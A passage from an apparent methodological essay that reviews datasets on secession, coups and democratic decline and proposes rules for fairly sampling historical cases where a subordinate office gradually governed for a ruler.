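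Combining lists does not solve the problem. Sambanis and colleagues pooled Minorities at Risk with two related lists published in 2003 and 2008, for a total of 237 movements, 52% of them violent. All three lists overlooked many of the same quiet groups, especially in Europe.

Many of the added movements may have been too small to matter. A minor party asking for regional autonomy has no realistic way to seize anything, so we learn little from its peaceful conduct. Sambanis and colleagues reply that the older lists also included some weak groups and had no clear rule for leaving out others. Getting back to 58% would also mean discarding about 200 of the 311 non-violent movements, not just a few borderline cases.

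Some movements that look peaceful may also turn violent later. Of the 464 movements that Sambanis and colleagues found up to 2012, 327 were still active that year. Most violent movements began peacefully, and violence took an average of six and a half years to appear. But the average movement had been active for about 30 years, so many of the peaceful ones had already had plenty of time to turn violent.

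Few of these disputes led to independence. In a random sample of 106 movements, weighted to represent the whole, about 80% won at least one concession from the state. Of the 303 concessions in the sample, 242 concerned autonomy and only 10 concerned independence. A government that gives a region control of its schools and later its taxes may be in the middle of a gradual power shift, or it may have settled the dispute for good, and we can't tell which from the fact that the movement is counted as peaceful.

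### Why the shares differ

The counts above give these shares of cases without violence.

| Cases | Number | What counts as violence | Share without violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Wasser, colonies with a legal route | 58 | 25 deaths in fighting | 91% |
| Griffiths and Wasser, successful movements only | 115 | 25 deaths in fighting | 77% |
| Sambanis and colleagues, self-rule movements | 459 | Any recorded violence over self-rule | 68% |
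| Griffiths and Wasser, all movements | 315 | 25 deaths in fighting | 59% |
| Griffiths and Wasser, regions joined by land | 203 | 25 deaths in fighting | 45% |
| Minorities at Risk, self-rule movements | 177 | Any recorded violence over self-rule | 42% |

Sambanis and colleagues report that 68% of the movements they studied involved no violence, compared with 45% of the secessionist regions joined by land in Griffiths and Wasser's count. The 68% is higher even though Sambanis and colleagues define violence more broadly, which should lower it. The most likely explanation is that their movements wanted less. Fewer than half ever demanded to leave the state, whereas Griffiths and Wasser count only movements that declared independence. The counts also cover different periods, one starting in 1900 and the other in 1945.

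A list of wars can't show what share of colonial independence cases were violent. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) lists 193 cases of a state taking part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003, counting only wars with at least 1,000 deaths. Of these cases, 124 date from the nineteenth century, and the list includes wars of conquest as well as wars of independence. Every case is violent because MacDonald was studying how states fought, particularly how they treated civilians.

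MacDonald's work does give a reason to distrust low counts of colonial violence. Officials described massacres as battles and executions as shootings of escaping prisoners, and researchers rarely collected testimony from colonial subjects. An earlier study of 84 cases found that 29% of colonial powers targeted civilians. MacDonald found 76%, and he thinks the difference comes partly from his larger sample and partly from recent historical research. An empire could hide a few dozen deaths more easily than a whole war, and under a threshold of 25 deaths, those would be enough to change a colony's classification from peaceful to violent.

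### Wars that changed policy elsewhere

Even an accurate count can mislead if the peaceful cases depended on the violent ones. Thomas and Thompson argue that the threat of violence, as much as violence itself, shaped how and when colonial powers left. They also argue that the end of one colony, or even one empire, is difficult to understand in isolation, because movements copied each other's methods and governments watched what happened elsewhere.

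From the early 1960s Portugal fought independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Officers tired of these wars overthrew the government in Lisbon in April 1974, and the new leaders agreed to give up the African empire. Cape Verde became independent in 1975 without a war on its own islands. A count by territory would record its independence as peaceful, although the movement that took power there had spent more than a decade fighting the Portuguese in Guinea-Bissau, and the change also required the seizure of power in Lisbon.

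France shows a similar pattern, though less clearly. It granted independence to Morocco and Tunisia in March 1956, less than two years after its defeat in Indochina and while it was fighting in Algeria. The French government had good reason to avoid another war. But both countries had also seen violence, and as protectorates they had kept their own rulers, which made independence easier to grant.

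Suppose that an empire has ten colonies, fights in two of them, and then frees the other eight because it can't afford more wars. A count would correctly show that 80% of its colonies left peacefully, but we couldn't conclude that the eight would have done so without the first two wars. All eight departures resulted from one change of policy, so a fair sample can't treat them as independent cases.

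Peaceful cases can also come in clusters. In Griffiths and Wasser's data, 20 of the 92 non-violent movements in regions joined by land succeeded, but 14 of those 20 were Soviet republics that became independent in 1991. Without them, the success rate of non-violent movements falls from 22% to 8%, below the 14% for violent ones. Which method appears to work better therefore depends on whether the count includes the collapse of one state.

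It is hard to prove that violence in one colony changed policy in others. MacDonald's list shows that colonial wars were common, but he does not use it to argue that they caused peaceful transfers in other colonies. Any effect was also uneven, since Portugal kept fighting for twelve years after France left Algeria. Peaceful examples probably had an influence too, because each new African state made it harder to claim that its neighbours were not ready for independence. Goldsmith and He found that declining empires fought less, but this could reflect exhaustion from colonial wars or from the two world wars.

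The biased data affected a conclusion about how cases influence each other, as well as the count of violent ones. The political scientist Barbara Walter argued that a state with many ethnic groups will refuse concessions to one of them to discourage the others from making demands. On that theory, peaceful demands in one region could fail because of possible demands in another. Sambanis and colleagues repeated Walter's analysis using their fuller list and corrected records of concessions, and found no support for the theory.

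A better test would compare an empire's willingness to negotiate with its colonies before and after it fought a costly war elsewhere, then check whether other empires changed at the same time. If only the empire that fought became more willing to negotiate, the war would be a likely cause. If all of them did, a wider change, such as the new rules at the United Nations, would be a better explanation.

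### Violence without seizure, and seizure without violence

The counts have a more basic limitation as evidence about seizures. Whether a transfer of power was a seizure depends on whether the old holder agreed to it, but the counts measure whether people fought, and the two often differ.

| | The old ruler agreed to the transfer | The old ruler did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fighting | Ghana, 1957 | Norway, 1905 |
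| Sustained fighting | Algeria, 1962 | Bangladesh, 1971 |

In June 1905, Norway's parliament declared the country's union with Sweden dissolved, without Swedish consent. Sweden accepted the separation that autumn after negotiations. Griffiths and Wasser treat Norway as one of three peaceful separations from states with two main parts. The other two are Slovakia's split from the Czech lands in 1993, which the two governments negotiated, and Syria's 1961 departure from the United Arab Republic, its union with Egypt. Syrian army officers carried out that departure in a coup. All three were non-violent by the definition in the data, but Syria's was a seizure, and Norway's began as one.

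Mass violence can also accompany independence that was agreed rather than seized. British rule in India ended by agreement in 1947, but the partition of the country led to massacres that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Ziltener and colleagues count only violence by the colonial power, so massacres like these would not make a decolonization violent in their data.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, counts as a negotiated transfer after a war if colonial rule ended in 1980, the date Ziltener and Künzler use, but as a bloodless seizure if it ended in 1965. The white minority government declared independence in November 1965 against Britain's wishes. This gave it a claim to legal authority, though settlers had run most internal affairs since 1923. African nationalists then fought a long war against the government, and talks in London in 1979 led to elections and recognized independence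 the next year.

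## Counts of how rulers and regimes lost power

Caesar and the English Parliament were fighting over who would govern a state, unlike colonies and breakaway regions, which leave one. Political scientists have compiled long lists of how such struggles for control play out, covering elections, fallen dictators, coups and declining democracies. They choose entries by written rules, so an obscure coup in a small country can be included as readily as a famous one, if someone reported it. But most of these lists start from an ending, such as a coup. Only the list of declining democracies starts from a usually gradual change and records how it ended.

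### Elections and fallen dictators

The longest record, in Przeworski's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), covers more than 3,000 elections held around the world between 1788 and 2008. Przeworski divides each country's history into spells of regular elections, which end with a coup, a civil war or some other constitutional breakdown. Within each spell he counts alternations, meaning peaceful changes of government through an election. On average, the first alternation took nine elections, the second 3.4 and the third 2.3. By 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had an alternation.

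Przeworski attributes the pattern to trust. Rulers who hand over office may face prison, exile or death, and they can't know how the winners will treat them until someone has tried it. Once one government has lost and survived, the next has less to fear. Breakdowns also became rarer as alternations accumulated. Germany's run of alternations ended in 1933 after three, Chile's in 1973 after five and Italy's in 1922 after six, and none on his list ended after more than six. That limit depends on which cases he counts, and would rise to nine if he included the Vichy regime, which replaced French democracy in 1940.

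Peaceful changes of government may become a habit, but the same figures could also arise because fragile countries drop out early. Suppose that half of all countries are fragile and have a 50% chance of a breakdown before each alternation, while the other half never break down. The average risk starts at 25%. After six alternations, only one in 64 of the fragile countries remains, and the average risk has fallen below 1%, even though no country's own risk has changed. On either explanation, a single rate for all elections since 1788 would be too high for countries with a long record of peaceful changes and too low for the others.

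Milan Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers dictators who held power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders, such as generals and ministers, overthrew more than two thirds of that group. Insiders therefore removed close to half of all the dictators covered.

These cases resemble a general turning on the government he serves, but each case in Svolik's count is a ruler leaving office, which can happen without a change in the ruling group. Some coups only replace one member of that group with another, while those in Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969 ended monarchies. The count also doesn't show what led to a ruler's fall, so a coup by an army that had been gaining influence for thirty years would be recorded the same way as one by a colonel with a recent grievance.

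Sometimes power shifts gradually towards the dictator. Svolik has argued that secrecy lets dictators weaken their allies without the allies noticing in time. Others reply that insiders usually see a purge coming, and that a purge often provokes a coup because its targets want to act while they still can. The side losing power then carries out the seizure, as Gustav III did in Sweden in 1772. A tally of coups by insiders includes coups by the side losing power as well as by the side gaining it.

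### Coups that failed

Lists of famous seizures leave out failed attempts as well as quiet endings. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, tried to record both successes and failures. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, with 227 successes and 230 failures.

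They began with 14 earlier lists, several of which had recorded only successes. After removing duplicates and matching dates, they had 1,259 alleged coups to check. They kept 450 of these and added seven from news reports. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of the discarded cases, and another 167 involved no open attempt to take power. Most of those 167 were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression.

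Even small differences in the rules change how many failures a list contains. Many earlier lists counted only coups by the armed forces. This tends to leave out failed civilian coups but keep successful ones, because civilian plotters who win over the army end up with soldiers on their side. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, for example, tried to take over in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. The seven-day rule, under which a coup succeeds only if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, counts the Soviet coup of August 1991 as a failure because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

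A historical comparison that leaves out failed seizures makes attempts look rarer and more likely to succeed than they were. About half of the recorded attempts failed. If 20 of 100 gradual shifts ended in a successful seizure, and attempts failed as often as they succeeded, another 20 shifts might have included a failed attempt. Someone would then have attempted a seizure in 40% of the shifts, twice the share that ended in one.

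Officers usually attempt a coup when they expect to win, so the recorded attempts come from the more promising situations, and their success rate of one half does not apply to every army. The failure of the other half suggests that plotters often believed they had a decisive opportunity when they did not.

A larger list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, includes conspiracies that never reached the stage of an open attempt.

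| List | Years | Successful | Failed | Conspiracies | Successes as a share of open attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | Left out | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% |

If the conspiracies count as failures, the Cline Center's success rate falls from 54% to 41%. It would be lower still if the list included every plot that officers abandoned without being caught. The total also keeps growing as researchers revisit old events. The Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded in one update, and 47 from a rival list in another. It has also reclassified a Brazilian case from December 2022 from an attempt to a conspiracy. Powell and Thyne still maintain their own list, which they updated for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they have announced substantial revisions.

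The success rate is fairly stable across the two lists, but it does not measure how often coups happen. Measuring that requires also counting the years in which a coup could have occurred but didn't. A later version of Powell and Thyne's list has 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). An attempt therefore took place in about 4% of country-years and succeeded in about 2%.

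That low yearly risk adds up. At a constant 2% a year, a country has a 33% chance of at least one successful coup within twenty years, whether or not power is gradually shifting there. The real risk is uneven, because a few countries, such as Bolivia, account for many of the attempts. But this rough figure gives a baseline for the kind of comparison Sekhon made with revolutions.

### How V-Dem defines a decline

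Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, relies on thousands of experts to score how democratic countries are. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) uses the index to find every sustained rise or fall between 1900 and 2019. Falls in democracies matter most here because they usually mean that power is moving from voters, courts and parliaments to the leader.

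A decline begins in a year when the score drops by at least 0.01, and it enters the data set only if the total drop is at least 0.10. A country whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.68, 0.64 and then 0.58 qualifies. The decline ends when the score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or does not change for five years.

A decline counts as a breakdown if the country drops below V-Dem's minimum standard for a democracy and either stops holding multiparty elections, holds an election that is not free and fair, or stays below the standard for five years. Maerz and colleagues found 96 declines that began in democracies.

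| Outcome by 2019 | Declines |
|---|---|
| Democracy broke down | 65 |
| The country recovered without falling below the minimum standard | 14 |
| The country fell below the standard but returned before the breakdown rule applied | 5 |
| The country settled at a lower level but stayed a democracy | 0 |
| Outcome unknown | 12 |

The outcome is unknown for eleven declines that were still under way and for the decline in Austria, which Germany occupied in 1938. Of the 84 declines with a known outcome, 77% ended in breakdown.

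This count comes closest to the evidence needed for the argument about gradual shifts, because the researchers first identify the change and then see how it ended. But it includes only fairly large declines. If a court stops a president after the score has dropped by 0.06, the case never enters the data. If there were another 84 declines of that kind, the share of all declines that ended in breakdown would be 39%, not 77%. The higher figure describes countries already in serious trouble, and the odds should be better for countries showing only the first signs.

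The decline also doesn't have to be gradual, because the rule sets a minimum size but no minimum length. One decline on the list, in North Macedonia, lasted only through 2000. A healthy democracy that lost 0.40 in the year of a sudden coup would qualify, although no power had been shifting beforehand. Anyone using the data to study gradual shifts would need to set a minimum length before looking at the outcomes.

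### How many breakdowns were seizures

A democracy can break down without a seizure of power. Maerz and colleagues compared the democratic declines in their data since 1946 with lists of coups. More than a third of the declines that ended in breakdown included at least one coup, usually towards the end. If the same share held for the whole period, about 22 of the 84 finished declines, or 26%, would have included one.

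That is a rough estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. Some of those coups may have come without any earlier erosion. But Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution denies him, and they removed 52 of them while building their list. A president who closes parliament overnight carries out a seizure by the definition used here, but a match against their list would not show it.

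Maerz and colleagues also report that no democracy survived a decline that included a successful coup, and suggest that military intervention almost never rescues a failing democracy. This is not very surprising, because a successful coup usually removes an elected government, which by itself tends to push a country below the minimum standard for democracy.

The mix of sudden and gradual losses of power has probably changed over time. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* describes a move away from sudden "executive coups" towards "executive aggrandizement", a slow process that Davidson calls an executive coup. Maerz and colleagues date the start of Turkey's decline to 2007 and the breakdown to 2014, and no single act in those years took power from the opposition. If Bermeo is right, a seizure rate calculated from the whole twentieth century would be too high for recent declines.

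### Breakdown and recovery

V-Dem researchers have published two results that seem to conflict. Boese, Edgell and colleagues found in *How democracies prevail* (2021) that only one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. But Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found in *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2024) that 48% of declines between 1900 and 2022 were reversed. Nord (2025) later reported reversals in 102 of 198 declines up to 2023, or 52%.

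Part of the difference arises because Boese and colleagues studied declines in democracies, while Nord and colleagues also included dictatorships that became harsher. Only 44 of the 98 turnarounds that Nord and colleagues counted began in a democracy. The larger part comes from when the researchers stopped following each case. In 39 of those 44 cases, democracy broke down before the country recovered, so the same country can count as a breakdown in one study and a turnaround in the other.

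Nord and Lindberg (2025) put both results on the same footing, using 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them, and 46% were reversed after a breakdown. The figures are approximate because some declines were still running, but for every 100 declines they imply something like this:

| Course of the decline | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Democracy survived | 20 |
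| Democracy broke down and then recovered | 46 |
| Democracy broke down and did not recover soon enough to count | 34 |

Their figures for the years since 1994 are less consistent. They put recoveries at 42% of declines and 54% of breakdowns, but 42% of the 64 declines in that period is 27, which is about two thirds of the 40 breakdowns they report rather than 54%.

Nord and colleagues count a recovery as a reversal only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline, because after a long gap they no longer treat the two as one process. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in a coup at the end of 1981, and the country began to democratize in 1992, so they treat the later change as a separate event. Under a thirty-year limit, it would count as a reversal.

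How long a recovery lasts also matters. Nord and colleagues report that 93% of turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. But of the countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to hold the restored level for five years after the turnaround ended. Kaufman (2025) describes similar trouble sustaining recovery in several countries that had voted out a leader with authoritarian aims, including the United States, where Donald Trump returned to office after Joe Biden's term.

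The American case has already changed category. Its outcome was unknown in the data up to 2019, but in January 2025 Nord and Lindberg named the United States as a democracy that had survived a decline. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) now puts American democracy under Trump back at its 1965 level. Similarly, Nord and colleagues open their paper with Zambia's recovery after its 2021 election, while the 2026 report uses Zambia to illustrate how fragile such recoveries can be. Ten of the 18 countries the report lists as becoming more democratic are recovering from an earlier decline, so more of these outcomes may need revising.

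Boese and colleagues found that democracies were more likely to survive a decline if their courts could constrain the executive and their democratic institutions had been strong in the past. Richer countries were less likely to enter a decline, but wealth was not associated with surviving one. These are correlations, and a leader who faces strong courts may also be weaker in other ways. Still, they suggest that a democracy's ability to avoid a decline is a poor guide to whether it will survive one.

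### Whether rulers saw it coming

The case of Parliament and the Crown suggested that rulers may concede power because they expect to lose it anyway. That reasoning assumes they judge their position correctly. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) tested it against the history of all democratizations since 1800. Rulers' deliberate choice to share power, whether to prevent a revolution or win support for a war, could explain up to about a third of cases. In more than two thirds, the evidence suggested that rulers had been trying to prevent democracy and weakened themselves by mistake.

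Some rulers called an election or started a war and lost. Others ignored public or military unrest until they were overthrown, or misjudged how to combine concessions with repression. The same kind of error could lead to a seizure or to a peaceful handover. If Treisman is right, many rulers who left peacefully had meant to stay, so peaceful exits are weaker evidence of foresight than they appear.

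His result covers only the rulers who lost, so it can't show how dangerous each of these decisions was. Suppose 100 dictators call an election they expect to win, and 90 do. A study of democratizations will count the ten who lost as having made a mistake, though calling an election was usually safe. Measuring the danger would require a list of dictators who took the same risks and kept power.

It is also hard to say who made the mistake. Przeworski recalls telling a reformer in Poland's communist regime that the communists would lose a competitive election. The reformer answered that what they would lose mattered more than whether they lost. He had evidently considered defeat and thought it bearable, while colleagues who expected to keep control may have been surprised. A researcher who codes the regime as a single actor must choose between these accounts.

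A ruler who makes a mistake at the end may still have noticed the gradual shift. A king may know that he has been losing power for twenty years and start a war in the hope of recovering it, only for the war to bring on the decisive event. Treisman's categories describe how the last step went wrong, not whether rulers had noticed their decline.

### What the lists miss

None of these lists is designed to record cases where a subordinate slowly takes over a ruler's work. In the Frankish kingdom, the mayors of the palace governed on behalf of the Merovingian kings for generations before one of them, Pepin, deposed the last king in 751. In Japan, the Hōjō family ruled as regents for the shoguns for more than a century and never took the title themselves. A modern equivalent of the Hōjō would not appear on any list of coups, and the nominal ruler would not count as having lost office. The country's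 V-Dem score might not change either, since a dictatorship is no more or less democratic when the chief of staff makes the decisions.

This gap is serious because people who cite the Mamluks or the Roman generals have in mind a ruler who delegates more and more to a capable servant. The available counts are much better on presidents who take power from parliaments and voters. Those presidents already hold the highest office, so they can often change the rules from within, while a servant who wants formal control may have to depose someone.

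The V-Dem scores also depend on judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert scores with less subjective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign in the latter of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, or that leaders may now use subtler methods, which experts notice but election results do not show. The second explanation fits Nord and Lindberg's report that in recent declines leaders usually attacked the media and civil society first, since a government could do that for years before it affected who won elections.

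This dispute affects the number of recent declines more than the share that ended in breakdown. That share is about 80% since 1900 and 82% since 1994, so removing doubtful recent cases would probably barely change the overall share.

For older cases, the more worrying problem is hindsight, which Møller found in work on medieval parliaments. An expert who scores Germany for 1930 knows what happened in 1933 and may give 1930 a lower score because of it. The data would then contain too many declines that ended badly.

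Maerz and colleagues checked their 65 breakdowns against three older lists of regime change, which recorded a breakdown during only 30, 26 and 11 of the same declines. The last figure is low partly because that list covers only 1946 to 2008. Measures of regime change generally agree very little, and much of their agreement is on conspicuous events such as elections and coups. A cautious researcher who kept only the breakdowns that every list confirms would therefore have too high a share of coups, which would bring back the bias towards dramatic endings that the lists were meant to avoid.

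## How to build a fair sample

Existing lists of coups and failing democracies leave out cases in which a servant gradually takes over a ruler's work, so anyone who wants to know how often such shifts end in a seizure has to collect the cases first. They need to choose the cases before looking up how each one ended, because bias usually enters when the person choosing already knows the endings.

### Write the entry rule first

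A researcher should be able to apply the entry rule, which defines the cases that belong in the sample, without knowing what happened later. "A kingdom whose ministers undermined the king" fails this test, because people tend to speak of undermining only after the king has fallen. A better rule for this kind of shift includes cases where a nominally subordinate office governs in a hereditary ruler's name for at least two generations. Someone in Japan in the year 1000 could have seen that the Fujiwara family governed in the emperors' name without knowing whether a Fujiwara would ever take the throne.

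Even that rule needs a clearer definition of "generation". The general Sima Yi took control of the Chinese state of Wei in AD 249. Two of his sons governed after him, and in 266 his grandson deposed the emperor and founded a new dynasty. Three generations of the family had governed in the emperor's name, but for only 17 years. The case qualifies and adds a seizure to the count if a generation means a handover within the family, but it doesn't qualify if two generations means about fifty years.

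The fifty-year version ensures that the shift was gradual, but it excludes every servant who took the throne quickly. A researcher who uses it can only report the chance of a seizure among arrangements that have already lasted fifty years. The count of years at risk should also start after year fifty, because no case on the list can have ended before then, and counting those earlier years as safe would make seizures look rarer than they are.

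### Take candidates from lists made for another purpose

Asking historians for examples of overmighty ministers would bring back the bias towards famous cases. A safer method is to start from a list compiled for other reasons, such as a list of hereditary monarchies, and check each entry for an office that meets the rule. Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies in a common format, has a list of polities that could be used for this. Its table of power transitions would be more useful for coding how the cases ended than for finding them.

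Most monarchies on such a list will have had no office of this kind, which makes the search slow. But those monarchies supply the comparison that Sekhon found missing from Geddes's table, because they show how often kings lost their thrones when no servant was governing for them.

If the list is too long to check in full, the researcher can draw monarchies at random within each region and period. This keeps the researcher from starting with famous cases such as the Franks, but it doesn't correct for states that left no records.

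### Keep the cases where a seizure was possible

The sample should also leave out ministers who had no means of taking the throne. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) advise researchers to choose negative cases only where the outcome was possible. For example, the United States had no social revolution in 1900, but few people would use it to test a theory of why revolutions happen.

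To identify cases where the outcome was possible, the researcher lists its possible causes, sets a cutoff for each, and keeps a case if at least one cause passes its cutoff. Suppose the possible causes of a seizure of power are command of the main army, the right to appoint officials, and a ruler who is still a child, each scored from 0 to 1 with a cutoff of 0.5. An office scoring 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 stays in the sample, while one scoring 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 drops out. Mahoney and Goertz allow a lower cutoff where a high one would exclude too many cases.

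The obvious objection is that the researcher needs a theory of what causes seizures before collecting the cases that might support it. If seizures depend on the palace guard, a rule based on the main army will exclude the wrong cases. *Appendix F: Negative Case Selection*, from a study of when governments intervene in foreign takeovers of companies, describes this difficulty in practice. Its author tried cutoffs at the median and at the average of each supposed cause, and with either one could rule out hardly any cases as irrelevant. The author also argues that choosing a cutoff is always subjective, and that keeping irrelevant cases is the smaller mistake because they make a real relationship look weaker but do not create a false one.

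That argument holds for testing causes, but a base rate depends more on which cases are included. If 20 of 100 offices that could have seized power did so, adding 100 powerless offices halves the share to 10%. Wrongly dropping 50 loyal offices from the original 100 doubles it to 40%. It is best to record the supposed causes at the time of entry and report the share both with and without the doubtful cases.

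The cutoff also can't show whether a regent's officers would have followed him. Finding that out takes a close study of the case. *Appendix F* suggests drawing cases for such a study at random from the negative cases where the supposed causes were strongest.

### Code entries and endings separately

The researcher should write down the possible endings and the length of the observation period before looking at how any case ended. Parliament's contest with the Crown counted as a reversal, a seizure or an absorption depending on the dates used, so a researcher who sets the dates afterwards can choose them to get a particular result.

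One person should then read the evidence up to the date of entry and decide whether the case qualifies, and a different person should decide how it ended. The separation will never be complete, because historians of the Franks all know how the Merovingians fell, but removing names and dates from the descriptions helps. The first coder might read that an official has commanded the army and appointed the governors for fifty years while the king presides at ceremonies, and decide from that alone whether the case qualifies.

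Two people should code each ending independently, but their rate of agreement can overstate how reliable the coding is. If each labels 80% of cases "no seizure", they will agree on 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement of 84% would therefore be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa measures this as (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Coders also need a way to mark what they don't know. The Seshat researchers use separate codes for present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent and unknown (*Data from: Navigating Polycrisis*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023). If the only codes were present and absent, a coder who found no record of a seizure would have to mark it absent.

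### Allow for unfinished cases and other endings

Some shifts are right-censored, which means they are still under way when observation stops. This happens when a shift began recently or the records end. Suppose a researcher finds 100 shifts and follows each for up to a century after it enters the sample.

| | First 50 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts under observation at the start | 100 | 50 |
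| Ended in a seizure | 10 | 10 |
| Ended in some other way | 20 | 10 |
| Still running when observation stopped | 20 | 30 |

Dividing the 20 seizures by all 100 shifts gives 20%, but this counts every unfinished shift as one that ended without a seizure. Dropping the 50 unfinished shifts gives 40%, but this leaves out the many that ran for decades without a seizure.

A better estimate calculates the chance of a seizure in each period and adds the results. In the first fifty years, 10% of the shifts ended in a seizure and 20% ended in some other way, so 70% were still running. In the next fifty years, 10 of the 50 shifts under observation, or 20%, ended in a seizure. Since only 70% of shifts lasted that long, this adds 14 percentage points (20% of 70%). The chance of a seizure within a century is 10% + 14% = 24%.

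The other endings are *competing risks*, meaning that once one occurs, a seizure can no longer end the same shift. A common mistake is to treat shifts that ended in these ways as unfinished too. The result is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%, which is an estimate of how often seizures would happen if nothing else could end a shift first.

Both calculations assume that the 20 shifts whose records stop after fifty years would have continued like the 50 whose records go on. That is doubtful if the 20 took place in modern states with stronger courts, or in small kingdoms whose archives burned in a coup.

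Absorption needs its own rule because it doesn't happen on a particular date. One option is to count a case as absorbed if the subordinate office is still governing when the observation period ends, and as unfinished if the evidence stops before then.

### Group the cases that influenced one another

Rulers and ministers learn from their neighbours and predecessors. The Fujiwara family had governed Japan through child emperors before the Hōjō regents, in the thirteenth century, governed it through child shoguns whom they brought from a branch of the Fujiwara. Counting the two families as unrelated cases overstates the amount of evidence in a sample.

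A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each linked group and ρ is the correlation between endings within a group. If 20 cases fall into groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 20 ÷ 2.5 = 8 independent cases. The correlation is hard to estimate from few cases, so removing each group in turn and recalculating is a useful additional check. In the data on secession, this check would have shown that the result depended on the fourteen Soviet republics.

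### A pilot on subordinate offices

A pilot shows which rules are unclear before anyone spends years on the full count. The pilot below is only an illustration. Its six candidates are well-known cases rather than a sample from a full list, so it breaks the rule about sampling frames. All six governed for more than fifty years. The dates are approximate, especially for the peshwas, hereditary chief ministers who gained power over several decades.

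| Office, and the ruler it governed for | Years | How its rule began | How its rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors of the palace, for the Merovingian kings of the Franks | 687–751 | Pepin of Herstal defeated the king and a rival mayor in battle | Pepin's grandson deposed the last king and took the throne |
| Fujiwara regents, for the emperors of Japan | 858–1068 | The head of the family governed for his young grandson, the emperor | An emperor whose mother was not a Fujiwara began to recover control |
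| Buyid emirs, for the Abbasid caliphs in Baghdad | 945–1055 | A Buyid army entered Baghdad and soon deposed the caliph | The Seljuk Turks took Baghdad |
| Hōjō regents, for the shoguns, Japan's military rulers | 1203–1333 | The Hōjō removed one shogun and installed his younger brother | Rebels fighting for Emperor Go-Daigo destroyed the family |
| Peshwas, for the Maratha kings in India | 1749–1818 | A strong king died and his heir became a figurehead | The British East India Company defeated the last peshwa |
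| Rana prime ministers, for the kings of Nepal | 1846–1951 | Jung Bahadur took power after a massacre of rival nobles | The king regained power after a revolt and talks in India |

On the simplest reading, only one of the six cases, the Frankish one, ended in a seizure by the subordinate. But four of the six began with a seizure, and the coder has to decide how to treat them. A strict researcher would exclude all four, because power changed hands suddenly and then stayed where it was. That would leave only the Fujiwara and the peshwas, neither of whom took the throne. Another researcher might treat the opening seizure as the end of an earlier shift. For example, the caliphs had been losing control to their soldiers for decades, and in 936, nine years before the Buyids arrived, one of them gave a general the title of chief emir.

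How to classify the Hōjō case depends on who counts as the old holder of power. The regents governed for the shogun, who held his own authority from the emperor. If the shogun is the old holder, outsiders ended the arrangement and he lost his office along with the regents. If the emperor is the old holder, his supporters' victory in 1333 was a reversal, but a brief one, because one of his generals had turned against him by 1336.

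The Buyids raise a different problem, because when their case ends depends on whether the coder follows the family or the caliphs. The Seljuks ended the family's rule when they entered Baghdad in 1055, but they took over its position, and the caliph still didn't govern. A coder who follows the caliphs would keep the case open until the twelfth century, when the caliphs recovered control of Baghdad and the land around it, and would record a reversal.

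The length of the observation period can also affect how a case is classified. Suppose the period lasts 150 years from the date of entry. The Fujiwara entered the sample in 908, fifty years after they began to rule, so their period ended in 1058 with the family still in charge. The rule suggested above would classify this as an absorption, although an emperor began to reverse the family's control ten years later.

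Even the Frankish seizure is open to dispute. Pepin's family had governed for decades by 751, so his grandson took only a title from the king. The same doubt applies to the whole pilot, because power had largely shifted before any of these offices met the entry rule. The pilot therefore measures how often a servant who already governs later removes the ruler, which is only part of what people mean when they ask how gradual shifts end.

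The five endings used so far also omit conquest by outsiders, which ended the rule of the Buyids and the peshwas. A full study would need to add it as another competing risk.

| What counts as a seizure | Seizures | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subordinate took the throne | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| The same, with the Sima family included | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| The same, but only for offices that had not begun with a seizure | 0 | 2 | 0% |
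| The subordinate ended the arrangement by taking control it did not already have | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| Anyone ended the arrangement by taking power without agreement | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| The subordinate seized power at the beginning or the end | 4 | 6 | 67% |

Every row is defensible, so a researcher should choose the main definition in advance and publish all the rows. The starting date matters in the same way. The six offices governed for a total of 688 years, with one seizure of a throne. Excluding the first fifty years of each, when the entry rule made a seizure impossible, raises the rate to one in 388 years.

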